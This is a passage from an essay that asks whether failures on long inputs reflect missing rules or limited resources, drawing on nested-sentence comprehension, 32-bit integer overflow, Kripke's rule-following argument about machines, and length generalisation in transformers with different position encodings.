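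This defence could excuse almost any failure. A stricter experiment would have the same people hear the sentences once and read them once on paper, with a pencil, and ask them both times to match every noun with its verb. If they already have the rule, they should succeed on paper at depths three and four without any examples.

### Does the limit depend on the language?

If the limit came only from the size of human memory, it should be much the same for speakers of every language. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, ran seven experiments on nested sentences with and without the middle verb. When that verb was missing, English readers generally read the last verb or the word after it faster, as if the faulty sentence were easier. German readers slowed down, which suggests that they noticed the missing verb.

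German requires commas around relative clauses, which might have helped German readers notice the missing verb. But when the researchers added commas to the English sentences in two further experiments, English readers still didn't slow down. The researchers proposed that German readers keep better track of upcoming verbs because German subordinate clauses put the verb at the end, so they are used to waiting for it.

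The contrast is weaker than it first looked. Häussler and Bader's students often accepted incomplete German sentences, and the illusion also appeared in a second German experiment that measured reading times instead of asking for judgements. German readers seem to be less prone to the illusion, but not immune. Stefan Frank and colleagues reported more telling evidence in 2016 from testing the same people in two languages. Dutch readers, whose memory was the same in both languages, showed the illusion in English but not in Dutch.

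Spanish gives further evidence that experience matters. Pañeda and Lago (2024), in *The Missing VP Illusion in Spanish*, cite an earlier experiment in which English and Spanish speakers both understood about 85% of sentences with one embedded clause. With two embedded clauses, English speakers understood about 40%, while Spanish speakers still understood about 85%.

Pañeda and Lago found that Spanish speakers experience the missing-verb illusion, in which a nested sentence seems acceptable even though it lacks a required verb. In the usual experimental word order, 77 participants accepted incomplete sentences more often than complete ones, by an estimated 65 percentage points. Spanish also allows the innermost verb to come before its subject, which breaks up the run of verbs at the end. With that order, the difference shrank to 45 points. In a second experiment, 80 participants also took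 a memory test in which they remembered letters while checking sums. Their scores didn't predict how strongly they experienced the illusion.

That null result is evidence against a simple shortage of storage. It is weaker evidence against interference, because a person could be good at remembering letters and still confuse two similar clauses. The effect of word order is harder to explain if a fixed amount of memory sets the limit.

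It doesn't follow that people store nested sentences as separate cases. Pañeda and Lago searched recent texts from Spain and found no doubly nested sentences of the type they tested, in either word order. Among sentences with one embedded clause, the verb-first order appeared 436 times and the other order 32 times. Participants' experience with these simpler sentences must have affected how they handled the doubly nested ones, and a lookup table with a separate entry for each case wouldn't allow that. Experience might have improved their use of a general rule, as practice improves mental arithmetic without adding new rules, or it might have shaped a procedure that was never general.

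### The case for a bounded ability

Peter Reich took the second view in 1969 and proposed a grammar that allows only one level of nesting. Real examples of double nesting soon counted against it. Some are easy to understand, such as one that Häussler and Bader quote: "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign yet." In an experiment that Trotzke and colleagues describe, German speakers judged doubly nested sentences grammatical almost three quarters of the time, even with little time to answer. A defender of bounded grammar can raise the limit to two or three, but then has to justify that number, usually by appealing to memory. Karlsson, too, traced the constraints to short-term memory.

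In *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Kornai argues more generally that natural languages are *regular*, meaning that a finite-state automaton can recognise all and only their sentences. Kornai's first argument is from economy. Speakers react the same way to strings of four or five nested nouns whether the number of verbs is right or off by one. If a grammar doesn't have to account for such strings, a finite automaton can handle all the remaining patterns, including lists of any length, and we should assume nothing more powerful.

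But the students who paired digits also did badly on long lists, even though their rule covered those lists. So people's failure to tell good strings from bad ones is what we'd expect on either view.

Kornai next argues that if the relevant part of the brain has at most 10⁸ cells with up to 1,000 states each, it has a finite number of states, however enormous, and so is a finite automaton. This is true, but it is equally true of any calculator or computer. Miller and Chomsky accepted it, and their own construction turns a grammar with a memory limit into a finite automaton. The argument settles what a brain can do with its internal memory, but not how the brain is organized.

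The last argument gives a smaller number. Kornai holds that anyone who has begun a grammatical sentence can always finish it in at most four more words. With no more than 10⁴ classes of word, at most 10¹⁶ states are then needed. However, a sentence that opens with five nested nouns needs five verbs, so the four-word limit assumes that such openings are ungrammatical, which is the point in dispute.

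Kornai's figures also make it unlikely that people learn a language one state at a time. A child would need at least 10¹² questions to identify an automaton of this size and could ask no more than a million in a lifetime. Kornai infers that human languages form only a small part of the regular languages. The possibilities could be narrower because many states share a few rules, as they do in a short grammar with a small memory. A language could then be regular in practice because of a resource limit, even though its speakers' rules set no bound.

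Neural networks support the bounded view better because they show how a limited ability could arise. In 1999 Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater trained simple recurrent networks, the kind Elman had used, on small artificial languages. Like people, the networks did worse on nested structures than on structures that branch to the right, although no one had given them a grammar with unlimited recursion. Later networks also matched the difference between languages. Pañeda and Lago describe models trained on English that predicted doubly nested sentences better when the middle verb was missing, while models trained the same way on German or Dutch predicted them better when it was present.

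These networks explain the effect of experience more directly than a fixed memory limit does. They show that the human pattern doesn't require a separate grammar and memory, which weakens any argument from that pattern to an unlimited rule, but they don't show that people lack such a rule. A network that predicts words from a recursive language may have learned an approximate version of the language's rule, with a memory that becomes less precise as nesting gets deeper. We can't infer whether the network or people have done this from the fact that they make the same errors.

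### Which findings fit both views?

Trotzke and colleagues concede that neither experiments nor corpora can show directly whether a sentence is unacceptable because the grammar excludes it or because people can't process it. A grammar that stops at three levels of nesting allows the same sentences as an unlimited grammar with enough memory for only three. The rarity of deep nesting and people's low ratings of it therefore fit both views. A gradual decline in accuracy as nesting deepens fits both as well, because the accuracy of a network without a separate rule can also decline gradually.

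The views differ over what should happen when memory increases and nothing else changes. People can add longer numbers on paper by a method they already know, so arithmetic fits the distinction well, at least for the written method. Pencil and paper might also let someone match each noun to its verb in a sentence nested to any depth. A defender of the bounded view could reply that this is puzzle-solving, not ordinary understanding, and Chomsky's own definition of an acceptable sentence excludes analysis on paper. Success would show that the person has a general procedure for nested sentences, but, as with written multiplication, it would not show that they use it without paper.

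## Does a 32-bit adder compute addition?

A computer's adding circuit should be easier to describe than the procedures people use for nested sentences, because engineers designed every part of it. Nobody designed those procedures, and we can't identify them by examining a brain. The circuit also gives wrong answers beyond a certain size. In Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 using ordinary 32-bit integers gives −2,147,483,648.

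### Why the sum turns negative

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. In ordinary binary, the 2³² patterns of 32 bits represent the numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. To include negative numbers, nearly all computers use *two's complement*, in which the leftmost bit counts as −2³¹ instead of 2³¹. This lowers the value of every pattern that starts with 1 by 2³² and leaves the rest unchanged, so the numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647.

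The largest number in 32-bit two's complement is written as a 0 followed by 31 ones. Adding 1 turns the ones into zeros and carries a 1 into the leftmost place, much as 0999 + 1 gives 1000. The result, a 1 followed by 31 zeros, stands for −2,147,483,648. This is an integer overflow, because the true sum is one more than the largest number in the range.

The circuit has not malfunctioned. Each of its 32 places has a unit that adds two bits and an incoming carry, outputs one bit and passes a carry to the left. The circuit drops any carry from the leftmost place. If we read the patterns as ordinary binary numbers, the output is always the remainder when the true sum is divided by 2³². This operation is called addition modulo 2³², and it works like a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The circuit does this correctly for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of patterns.

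The circuit operates on the bits in the same way however we read them, but whether a particular output is an overflow depends on the reading. If we read the bits in the first example as ordinary binary, the circuit added 1 to 2,147,483,647 and correctly got 2,147,483,648. Adding 1 to a pattern of 32 ones gives 32 zeros, which is an overflow in ordinary binary (4,294,967,295 + 1 = 0) but correct in two's complement (−1 + 1 = 0).

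### A search that fails on long lists

Overflow can break a program even when its inputs and its answer all fit in 32 bits. A *binary search* finds a target in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating on the other half. A typical program records the ends of the remaining part as *low* and *high*, and calculates the midpoint as (low + high)/2, rounded down.

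In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that this line can fail once a list has roughly a billion items (2³⁰). Jon Bentley had proved such a program correct and tested it in *Programming Pearls* (1986), but the fault went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version had been in Java's standard library for about nine years when the fault broke someone's program.

Suppose a list has 1.5 billion items, in positions 0 to 1,499,999,999, and the target is near the end. The first midpoint is 749,999,999, so *low* moves up to 750,000,000. The next sum, 750,000,000 + 1,499,999,999, should be 2,249,999,999, but it overflows to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about −1 billion, and Java stops the program because no list has an item at a negative position. If the target is in the first half of the list, *high* moves down, the sums never overflow and the search succeeds.

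One of Bloch's repairs is to calculate low + (high − low)/2. This is equivalent to the original formula for mathematical integers, but no step exceeds *high*, so nothing overflows. Another repair keeps the sum but replaces the division with Java's >>> operation, which shifts every bit to the right and fills the leftmost place with 0. The bits of the sum are correct when read as an ordinary binary number, and shifting them by one place halves that number.

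In 2008 Bloch had to correct the fix suggested for C, because the C standard doesn't define the result of a signed overflow, even though the circuit still produces a definite output.

Two replies appeared within days. *Broken algorithm, or broken language?* (2006) argued that the algorithm was not broken, and Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed languages that rely on machine arithmetic. They are right about the algorithm, which is correct for mathematical integers. But the Java program isn't quite that algorithm, because its plus sign means addition modulo 2³².

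It is also unclear whether the program lacked a resource. Computing the sum in 64 bits would fix the error by using more memory with the same formula, but rewriting the formula would also fix it without using more memory. By the memory-aid test, the program had a sound rule and too little space, even though a better rule would have worked in the same space.

Software for *arbitrary-precision arithmetic* removes the fixed width. It can store a long number as a row of 32-bit blocks, add the blocks from the right, and keep the carry that the circuit would otherwise drop. A gigabyte of memory can hold a number with about 2.4 billion decimal digits. When memory runs out, such a program normally stops with an error instead of giving a wrong sum. The circuit is now used to add one column at a time in a general algorithm, as the table of 200 cases is on paper.

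### What addition has to remember

Such software needs a lot of memory to store numbers but hardly any to add them. Suppose the digits of two numbers arrive in pairs, starting from the right, and a machine writes each digit of the sum as it goes. The machine only has to store whether it is carrying a 1, so a finite-state automaton with two states can add numbers of any length. Engineers can build one as a *serial adder*, which reuses a single unit for each pair of digits and stores the carry for the next.

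A finite automaton can add numbers of any length in this way, but however many states it has, there are some numbers it can't multiply. To multiply 1,000 by 1,000, it reads four pairs of digits and writes four zeros, then has to write two more zeros and a 1 after the inputs have ended. For 10ⁿ × 10ⁿ, it has to write *n* − 1 more zeros before the 1, so it has to keep count. With nothing left to read, its next state depends only on its current one. If it has fewer than *n* states, it will have returned to an earlier state by the time the 1 is due, and it will go on writing zeros forever.

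### Kripke's argument about machines

Saul Kripke explained this difference between adding and multiplying in a 1984 lecture against *functionalism*, the view that a state is mental because of its role, not its material. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript. One version of functionalism compares the mind to software. The same program can run on gears or on electronic circuits, so "carrying one" is not any particular physical process. Kripke asked what could make a program in someone's brain a program for multiplying.

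A brain has limited storage, so the realistic comparison is with a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can give the product of every pair of numbers. This counts against the natural answer that a brain that multiplies gives the product of any two numbers.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and can multiply numbers of any size. Kripke replied that a Turing machine is an abstract program, and that every physical copy of a program sometimes goes wrong and eventually breaks down. The copy's actual outputs therefore fit other functions besides multiplication. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product when the numbers are less than *N* and zero otherwise. *N* is a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so nobody will ever encounter a case where the two functions differ.

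A functionalist can answer that the device would give the product of larger numbers too if it never malfunctioned. Burgess considers Kripke's response to this the most important point in the lecture. Whether a device has malfunctioned depends on what its program is supposed to do, so malfunctioning is not a physical property like mass. A device that gives zero for numbers above *N* has malfunctioned as a multiplier but worked correctly as a nultiplier. We can't use malfunctions to choose between the programs, because we have to choose a program before we can identify a malfunction. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle in which we need to idealize a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but need to know the function to idealize the behaviour.

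The difficulty about storage doesn't arise for addition, because a serial adder needs only two states. But a real serial adder wears out, so the point about malfunctions still applies.

Kripke's better-known example is about what a person means by "plus". In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant *quaddition*, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both functions. Feser (2012) applies the example to computers in *kripke contra computationalism*. A machine that answers 5 could be a malfunctioning adder or a working quadder.

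We rarely notice this problem with real computers because their designers have told us what they are for. Kripke imagined a machine that fell from the sky. If a 32-bit adder did, we couldn't tell from examining it whether the leftmost bit counts as 2³¹ or −2³¹. A reader of Feser's post described a device that takes 0101 and 1010 and gives 1111, which could be the binary sum 5 + 10 = 15. But if we swap the labels for high and low voltage, the same device takes 1010 and 0101 and gives 0000.

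The force of the argument depends on how the adder is described. Addition modulo 2³² has a finite number of cases. Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and the circuit could depart from this description only by breaking down. Addition of whole numbers has infinitely many cases that the circuit can't handle correctly even when it is working as designed.

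### Do normal conditions settle the function?

In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argued that a very minor elaboration of the standard account of computing a function avoids circularity. The simplest such account, which Schweizer finds in Kripke and several others, requires a mapping between a system's physical structure and the abstract procedure. To exclude breakdowns, we could add that the system must be operating normally. This condition helps only if we can define normal operation without mentioning the function.

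Chip makers do something similar when they specify a supply voltage and a temperature range. Within those limits, a 32-bit adder outputs sums modulo 2³². Outside them, it may output anything. The makers choose the limits because the chip adds correctly within them, but the limits are physical, and anyone can check whether a chip is within them. A sceptic could choose a temperature at which one unit always outputs 0, and at that temperature the chip does compute a different function. This is consistent with the chip computing addition modulo 2³² within the specified limits.

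This is a good reply to the point about malfunctions, but the circuit still has only 32 bits, so it gives a negative result for 2,147,483,647 + 1 even at the right voltage and temperature.

Theories of meaning face both problems. Some philosophers hold that what people mean by "plus" depends on their *dispositions*, the ways they would answer if asked. But people make mistakes and can't take in very large numbers, so their dispositions don't match addition. These philosophers can appeal instead to the answers people would give in ideal conditions. As Guardo (2012) explains in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, this is circular if ideal conditions are defined as those in which people give the right sum. Kripke thought a little experimentation would show that no other definition works. Guardo objects that Kripke never proved this, but he also rejects the appeal to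 ideal conditions, because he thinks the dispositions it requires don't exist.

### What if memory were unlimited?

In 1990, Jerry Fodor defended the claim that if people had unlimited memory, they would, other things being equal, be able to add any two numbers. Kripke had already dismissed such claims as science fiction, because nobody knows what would happen to a person whose brain was stuffed with enough extra matter. Fodor answered that scientists accept laws about frictionless planes and perfectly elastic molecules without knowing what else would be true in a world that contained them.

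Martin Kusch replied in 2005 that the ideal gas law belongs to an established body of theory, approximates the behaviour of real gases, and becomes more accurate when physicists account for the attraction between molecules. He argued that none of this is true of a claim about brains the size of a universe.

Kowalenko (2009), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, defends Fodor by arguing that some idealizations are meant to isolate one process from others that interfere with it, even if they predict what actually happens less well. Adding could be such a process, provided it is separate from memory. Kowalenko cites a study in which older children and adolescents answered arithmetic problems faster than younger ones but no more accurately, and infers that the groups differed in working memory efficiency, not in their understanding of arithmetic.

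That is some evidence that memory can improve while the procedure stays the same. But the improvement is small, and it doesn't show that the procedure would stay the same if memory were unlimited. Kowalenko illustrates the worry with the example of heating a car's spark plugs to a million degrees, which would melt the engine instead of making the car faster. The reply is that a law about adding doesn't have to predict what else would happen in a brain with enormous memory.

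Computers provide better evidence because we can give them more memory. The same arbitrary-precision program can add longer numbers on a machine with two gigabytes than on a machine with one, so Kusch's complaint that we can't approach the ideal case doesn't apply. Eventually, though, the processor has to change too. A processor that gives each byte a 32-bit address can address only 2³² bytes, about 4.3 billion. To use more memory in the same way, it needs wider addresses, and so different circuits. A Turing machine avoids this problem because it moves along its tape one square at a time and doesn't use addresses.

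### Leaving memory out of the description

These are two of the many ways to imagine a computer with unlimited memory. Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, think that Kripke's deepest objection depends on this variety. A person with unlimited memory might have a carbon brain or a silicon one, and perhaps one version would add and the other would quadd. To decide which version shows what the actual person means, we would have to know that already.

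They propose abstracting from memory limits instead of idealizing them. Idealizing gives a system a property it doesn't have, as when a physicist treats the weight on a pendulum as having no size. Abstracting leaves a property out, as when the physicist doesn't mention the pendulum's temperature. We could give someone's memory many false values, but there is only one way to leave it out.

An obvious objection is that a person's answers depend on how much they can remember, so we can't predict those answers from a description that leaves out memory. Podlaskowski and Jones respond by distinguishing competence from performance. They argue that some traits are necessary for having a disposition, and others only for displaying it. Their analogy is a computer that has the processor and memory to run a game but lacks a good enough monitor to show it.

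Kripke had also objected to this use of the distinction. He argued that we can't say which traits belong to a person's competence with "plus" unless we already know whether the person means addition or quaddition. Podlaskowski and Jones answer that general facts about what competence with any word requires could determine which traits matter, and they leave the details to psychology.

If we ignore the number of places in a 32-bit adder, what remains is a unit that handles one place and a connection that passes the carry to the left. These are the parts of a general algorithm for addition. But ignoring the number of places is justified only if it is a limit on what the circuit does, rather than part of its function. On a clock, returning to one after twelve is part of the system. Some checksums and random-number generators likewise depend on addition modulo 2³², and they can use the same circuit.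 A general account of competence doesn't determine whether to treat the circuit as an adder with too few places or as a complete device for addition modulo 2³².

*Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski 2012) attributes another reply to Simon Blackburn and Neil Tennant. On this view, to mean addition by "plus", people only need to be able to add any single column, not to have a disposition to add numbers of every size. The table of one-digit sums is small enough to check completely, so it has no untested cases for a sceptic to exploit.

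Podlaskowski objects that adding also requires working through the columns in the right order, and nobody can keep that up for a trillion columns. Someone with wandering attention and almost no working memory might get each column right on its own and still be unable to add. This objection has less force against a serial adder, because the digits arrive in order, the machine stores the carry, and the same unit handles every column. Doubting that the unit will behave the same way at the trillionth column is a doubt about breakdowns, which we can answer by stating the conditions in which the unit works.

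The reply doesn't apply to every operation. Podlaskowski points out that joining two sentences with "and" involves whole sentences, which may be too long for anyone to take in. Multiplication is an intermediate case, because each step of the written method is small, but the partial results someone has to keep get longer as the numbers do.

### Looking at the parts

Several commenters on Feser's post thought the answer was to inspect the circuit. David Chalmers's account of *implementation*, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out, makes this idea more precise. Hilary Putnam had argued that even a rock implements every finite automaton, because we can match the states it passes through to the automaton's states in any way we like. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers objected that Putnam had matched only one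 run. A system implements an automaton only if it would make the right transition from every state, including states it never actually enters.

This condition is still too weak. Chalmers compares a device that outputs zero for every number with one that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a record of past inputs to the simple device, it meets the condition for implementing the complicated one. Chalmers therefore divides each state into parts, requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the system, and requires the regions to affect one another as the parts do in the abstract computation.

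Under this stricter condition, a stored table of sums and a machine that does column addition implement different computations, even where they give the same answers. The condition also distinguishes an ordinary adder from a machine that quadds by comparing both numbers with 57, because that machine needs a part that makes the comparison and the adder has no such part. Similarly, an ordinary multiplier doesn't compare anything with *N*. On Chalmers's account, a machine without the structure a procedure requires doesn't implement that procedure at all, which rules out describing the multiplier as a nultiplier with a missing part, as a sceptic might.

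The drawback of this precision is that the 32-bit adder implements only a 32-bit automaton. Rescorla accepts this kind of consequence in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, arguing that a system implements a computational model only if the model describes it accurately. A computer scientist may find it useful to describe a desktop computer as having infinite memory, but the computer doesn't literally implement that description.

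Rescorla also notes that an accurate description can be incomplete, as when a program in a high-level language leaves out the circuitry. This suggests a way to combine the two accounts. A description that gives a computer infinite memory is false, but one that leaves out the amount of memory, as the instructions for column addition do, is only incomplete. Arbitrary-precision software can therefore literally follow a general algorithm on a finite machine, and the memory limit is a further fact about the machine.

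The 32-bit circuit on its own is different, because it has 32 copies of a unit and no instruction to continue to another place. It is most accurate to say that the circuit computes addition modulo 2³², and that people use it to add whole numbers in the range where this gives the same result as ordinary addition. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner, 2018) concludes that we may never know what computers are unless someone solves Kripke's problem. That seems too pessimistic, because a circuit's structure and working conditions rule out most of the strange alternatives. The main question they leave open is whether the circuit's width is a limit or part of what it computes.

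### What could replace a designer's intention?

Designers can usually answer that question for a circuit. Nobody wrote the procedure inside a trained neural network, so in this respect it is more like a brain than a circuit.

A designer's intention may reveal little about a system's competence. Burgess begins with the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of "function", which covers both a thing's activity and its purpose. Natural and artificial hearts both pump blood, but an artificial heart also has a purpose, because someone designed it to do so. If a natural heart is a product of evolution alone, nobody intended it to pump blood. Competence, as the procedure a system has, belongs with activity. Bloch intended the search program to work on every list, which is why we call its failure a bug, but the program still contained an incorrect midpoint formula.

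Developers also have intentions for their networks. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value, and that these come from design intention. On such a view, a model that gives the wrong total for a 20-digit sum has made a false statement, whatever process produced it. This lets us judge the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model has a general algorithm for addition. Intentions can also conflict. Buechner asks which user of a computer gets to decide what it computes, and a language model has far more users than most machines.

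The *training objective* is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For a network that learns sums from examples, it is typically the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose that no example has numbers longer than 12 digits. A network that computed addition would then have exactly the same score as an equally confident network that gave the correct sum for numbers of up to 12 digits and zero for anything longer, so neither function is better by this objective. Feser reports a similar point by Buechner about natural selection, that for any program evolution might have given us, there is another with equal survival value.

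Training also favours some solutions over others with the same score. For example, developers often add a penalty for large weights. Some philosophers have argued that people mean multiplication rather than nultiplication because multiplication is the simplest function that fits their answers. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. A penalty on weights is an explicit measure that needs no interpretation, but it measures the size of the numbers in a particular network. It may well favour a shortcut that works up to 12 digits over a full addition procedure.

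Followers of the philosopher David Lewis avoid human measures by holding that some functions are more natural than others, independently of us, and that our answers pick out the natural one even if they don't match it perfectly. Burgess finds this impossible to believe. Even if the view is true of what people mean by their words, it wouldn't follow that a network has the procedure for the most natural function that fits its training data.

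The training data have the same gap beyond 12 digits, and gaps within that range too, since the examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. A language model's richer data include textbooks that state the rule for carrying, but a model could learn to repeat the rule without using it to add. The people who wrote the textbooks meant addition, but their intention doesn't establish that the model computes it.

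The *internal mechanism* is the best candidate, and it is easier to examine in a network than in a brain. A network's developers know every weight and can run the network on a 20-digit sum to see what it does. They can test any claim about its output on a particular input, within the computer's limits of memory and time, but no number of tests covers every length. The weights also don't fully determine the output, because computers round the numbers inside a network to a limited precision, and the same weights can give a different answer when the rounding changes. Anyone who describes the network's procedure has to decide whether to include the rounding.

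Researchers can also know every weight in a network without knowing what procedure it follows. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) argues that the usual contrast between statistics and rule-following is far too generic to settle whether language models can do mathematics. A network trained to produce likely answers could contain one routine that it applies to every column, or 12 separate routines. Researchers can find evidence for one description over the other by disabling part of the network, because the two descriptions predict different effects.

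Knowing the mechanism still leaves Kripke's question about errors open. In a transformer, the same weights hold the procedure and control how the network finds earlier digits. If a transformer uses one routine for every column but picks out the wrong digits in a 20-digit sum, we could say it has a general algorithm with a limit on addressing, or an algorithm with a faulty instruction for finding digits. Our choice of description should depend on what goes wrong inside the network when its input gets longer.

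## Why do transformers fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on?

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can run on an input of any length. But when an input is longer than those in training, some tokens are at positions that never occurred in training, some pairs of tokens are farther apart than any training pair, and attention is divided among more tokens. The task may also require more sequential steps than the network has layers. Any of these can cause a wrong answer, but only some of them resemble a shortage of resources.

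### How position enters the scores

An attention layer has several *heads*, which score tokens separately. Each head computes two lists of numbers for each token, a *query* and a *key*. To score an earlier token at position *t* for the current token at position *n*, the head multiplies each number in the current token's query by the matching number in the earlier token's key and adds up the products. We write this score as qₙ·kₜ. A function called *softmax* then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives proportions that sum to one.

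Position encodings change the score in different ways. In the table, xₜ is the token's own list of numbers, and θ is a fixed rate.

| Encoding | Score |
|---|---|
| Learned absolute | qₙ·kₜ, with the query computed from xₙ + pₙ and the key from xₜ + pₜ, where training sets a separate vector p for each position |
| Sinusoidal absolute | the same, but pₜ consists of sin(*t*θ) and cos(*t*θ) for several rates θ |
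| Rotary (RoPE) | qₙ·R(*t* − *n*)kₜ, where R(*t* − *n*) turns the *i*th pair of numbers in the key through the angle (*t* − *n*)θᵢ |
| Linear bias (ALiBi) | qₙ·kₜ − *m*(*n* − *t*), where *m* is a fixed positive number |
| None | qₙ·kₜ |

A learned absolute encoding is a table of vectors, one for each position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) proves that training on inputs of up to 16 tokens never adjusts the vector for position 17. That vector keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training penalizes large weights. The model therefore has enough memory for position 17 but hasn't learned a vector for it.

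A sinusoidal encoding defines a value for every position, but later positions can have values that never occurred in training. For example, a wave that repeats every 1,000 tokens completes only a tenth of its cycle in the first 100. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 tokens and found that activity in the first layer was similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. They suggested that unfamiliar encoding values cause the failures, even with relative encodings.

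A sinusoidal model could avoid this problem. Since sin(*n*θ)sin(*t*θ) + cos(*n*θ)cos(*t*θ) = cos((*n* − *t*)θ), suitable weights would make the score depend only on the distance between two tokens. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, show that a single head can copy from a fixed distance in this way, but that fitting the head at the training length doesn't select this solution. This looks like a general rule that the network could represent but didn't learn.

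ALiBi is defined at every distance, but it limits which rules an attention head can implement. Its bias is a straight line, which is highest at one end, so on position alone a head can favour the nearest token but never the third one back. Singh and colleagues trained one-layer models to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With ALiBi, accuracy was about 0.97 for one place back and at most 0.13 for two, where guessing would score 0.05. A shortage that appears only on long inputs can't explain the drop in accuracy.

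A model with no positional encoding can still infer something about order, because attention at each position covers only that position and the ones before it. Suppose every input begins with a special start token and a head spreads its attention evenly. The start token then gets half of the attention at position 2, a third at position 3 and 1/*n* at position *n*. Later layers can compute the position from that share. But within a single layer, swapping two earlier tokens doesn't change the result at the last position. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that this lack of position-aware mixing within a layer often hurts performance.

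The shares also get closer together at later positions. The shares at positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, while those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about 0.000001. A network that rounds its numbers eventually cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. This is a resource limit, because the rule is the same at every position and fails only when the network lacks the precision to apply it.

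### Copying from three places back

Singh and colleagues compared learned absolute and rotary encodings on a simple task in which the model has to output, at each position, the token from three places earlier (out[i] = in[i−3]). Given G, K, B, M, R, it should output G at the fourth position and K at the fifth. The transformer had two layers with four heads each and was trained on inputs of at most 16 tokens.

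The rotary model scored 1.00 at length 48. The absolute model scored 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48. These scores are close to the share of positions that had occurred in training, since the first 16 positions make up 67% of the input at length 24, 50% at 32 and 33% at 48. The absolute model was still accurate at those 16 positions but performed at chance after them. If chance accuracy is 1 in 20, the expected score at length 48 is 0.37.

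Accuracy at individual positions drops abruptly after the sixteenth. The overall score averages across positions and declines gradually, which could misleadingly suggest that the model has learned a general rule but applies it less reliably to longer inputs.

The researchers also measured where the heads put their attention. In the rotary model, the copying head put most of its attention three places back, and its attention varied with distance in the same way at lengths 16 and 48. In the absolute model, the corresponding head's attention also peaked three places back on inputs of up to 16 tokens, but at length 48 it was spread out with no clear target.

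A one-layer version of the task tests only the last position, so it shows what the absolute head does when every relevant position is new. With a shift of two and a penalty on large weights, the head's attention settled near position 13 (counting from 0), which is the correct position to copy from in a 16-token input. On longer inputs the head still favoured that position, and accuracy was about 0.09. Unlike the rotary head, it had learned a fixed position instead of a distance.

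### Why training finds one solution and not the other

Each encoding has a solution that works at every length. For example, the vectors in an absolute table could follow the sinusoidal pattern. But training changes each number in a network according to its effect on the training error, and the vectors for positions beyond 16 have no effect on that error, so training does not push them toward the correct values. Addition and its rivals were equally good by the training objective for the same reason.

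A rotary model has no separate weights for each position, so correcting a rule at one position corrects it everywhere. For example, if its weights give the highest score to the token three places back in a 16-token input, they give a token at that distance the same score in a 48-token input.

However, an input of 48 tokens also contains distances from 16 to 47, which never occurred in training. The rule would fail if one of those distances happened to score higher than three. Singh and colleagues explain why this doesn't happen. In the trained head, all the keys share a large common component, and the queries share the same component turned through the angles for three places. On average, a token at distance *d* then has a score proportional to

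Σ *w*ᵢ cos((*d* − 3)θᵢ),

where the weights *w*ᵢ are positive or zero and sum to one. At *d* = 3 every cosine is 1, so no other distance can score higher. In the two-layer model, this common component made up about 98% of the keys' strength (their average squared length) in the successful rotary head, and about 4% in the failing absolute head.

They prove that no other arrangement puts the highest possible average score on the target, but not that training has to find it. Their control experiment shows that a rotary encoding isn't enough by itself to make a model work on longer inputs. When they replaced softmax with unnormalized scores in a one-layer model with a shift of two, accuracy was 0.96 within the training range but 0.07 at length 48. That model had fitted the distances in its training data and left the scores at other distances more or less arbitrary. So the same encoding can support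 either a general rule or a fit that works only at the trained distances, depending on the rest of the network.

### When rotary encoding hurts

The shift task used short inputs, but at the scale of a language model some of the rotations become a problem. Each pair of numbers turns at its own rate. Fast pairs complete many full turns within the training range, so training covers every angle, but slow pairs may not complete even one. If a pair turns by one degree per token and the training inputs have 100 tokens, it never turns by more than 99 degrees in training. At a distance of 180 tokens it has turned 180 degrees, and a match that raised the score for nearby tokens now lowers it.

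In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect in three open language models, Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo. In a typical head, the queries form one tight group and the keys another, and the two groups point away from each other, so most scores are negative. The key of the first token is unusually short, which keeps its score near zero and therefore above the rest. The head puts most of its attention on this token, called a *sink*, unless another token matches the query well. Softmax proportions must sum to one, so even when a head has nothing to retrieve, its attention has to go somewhere, and the sink is a harmless place for it.

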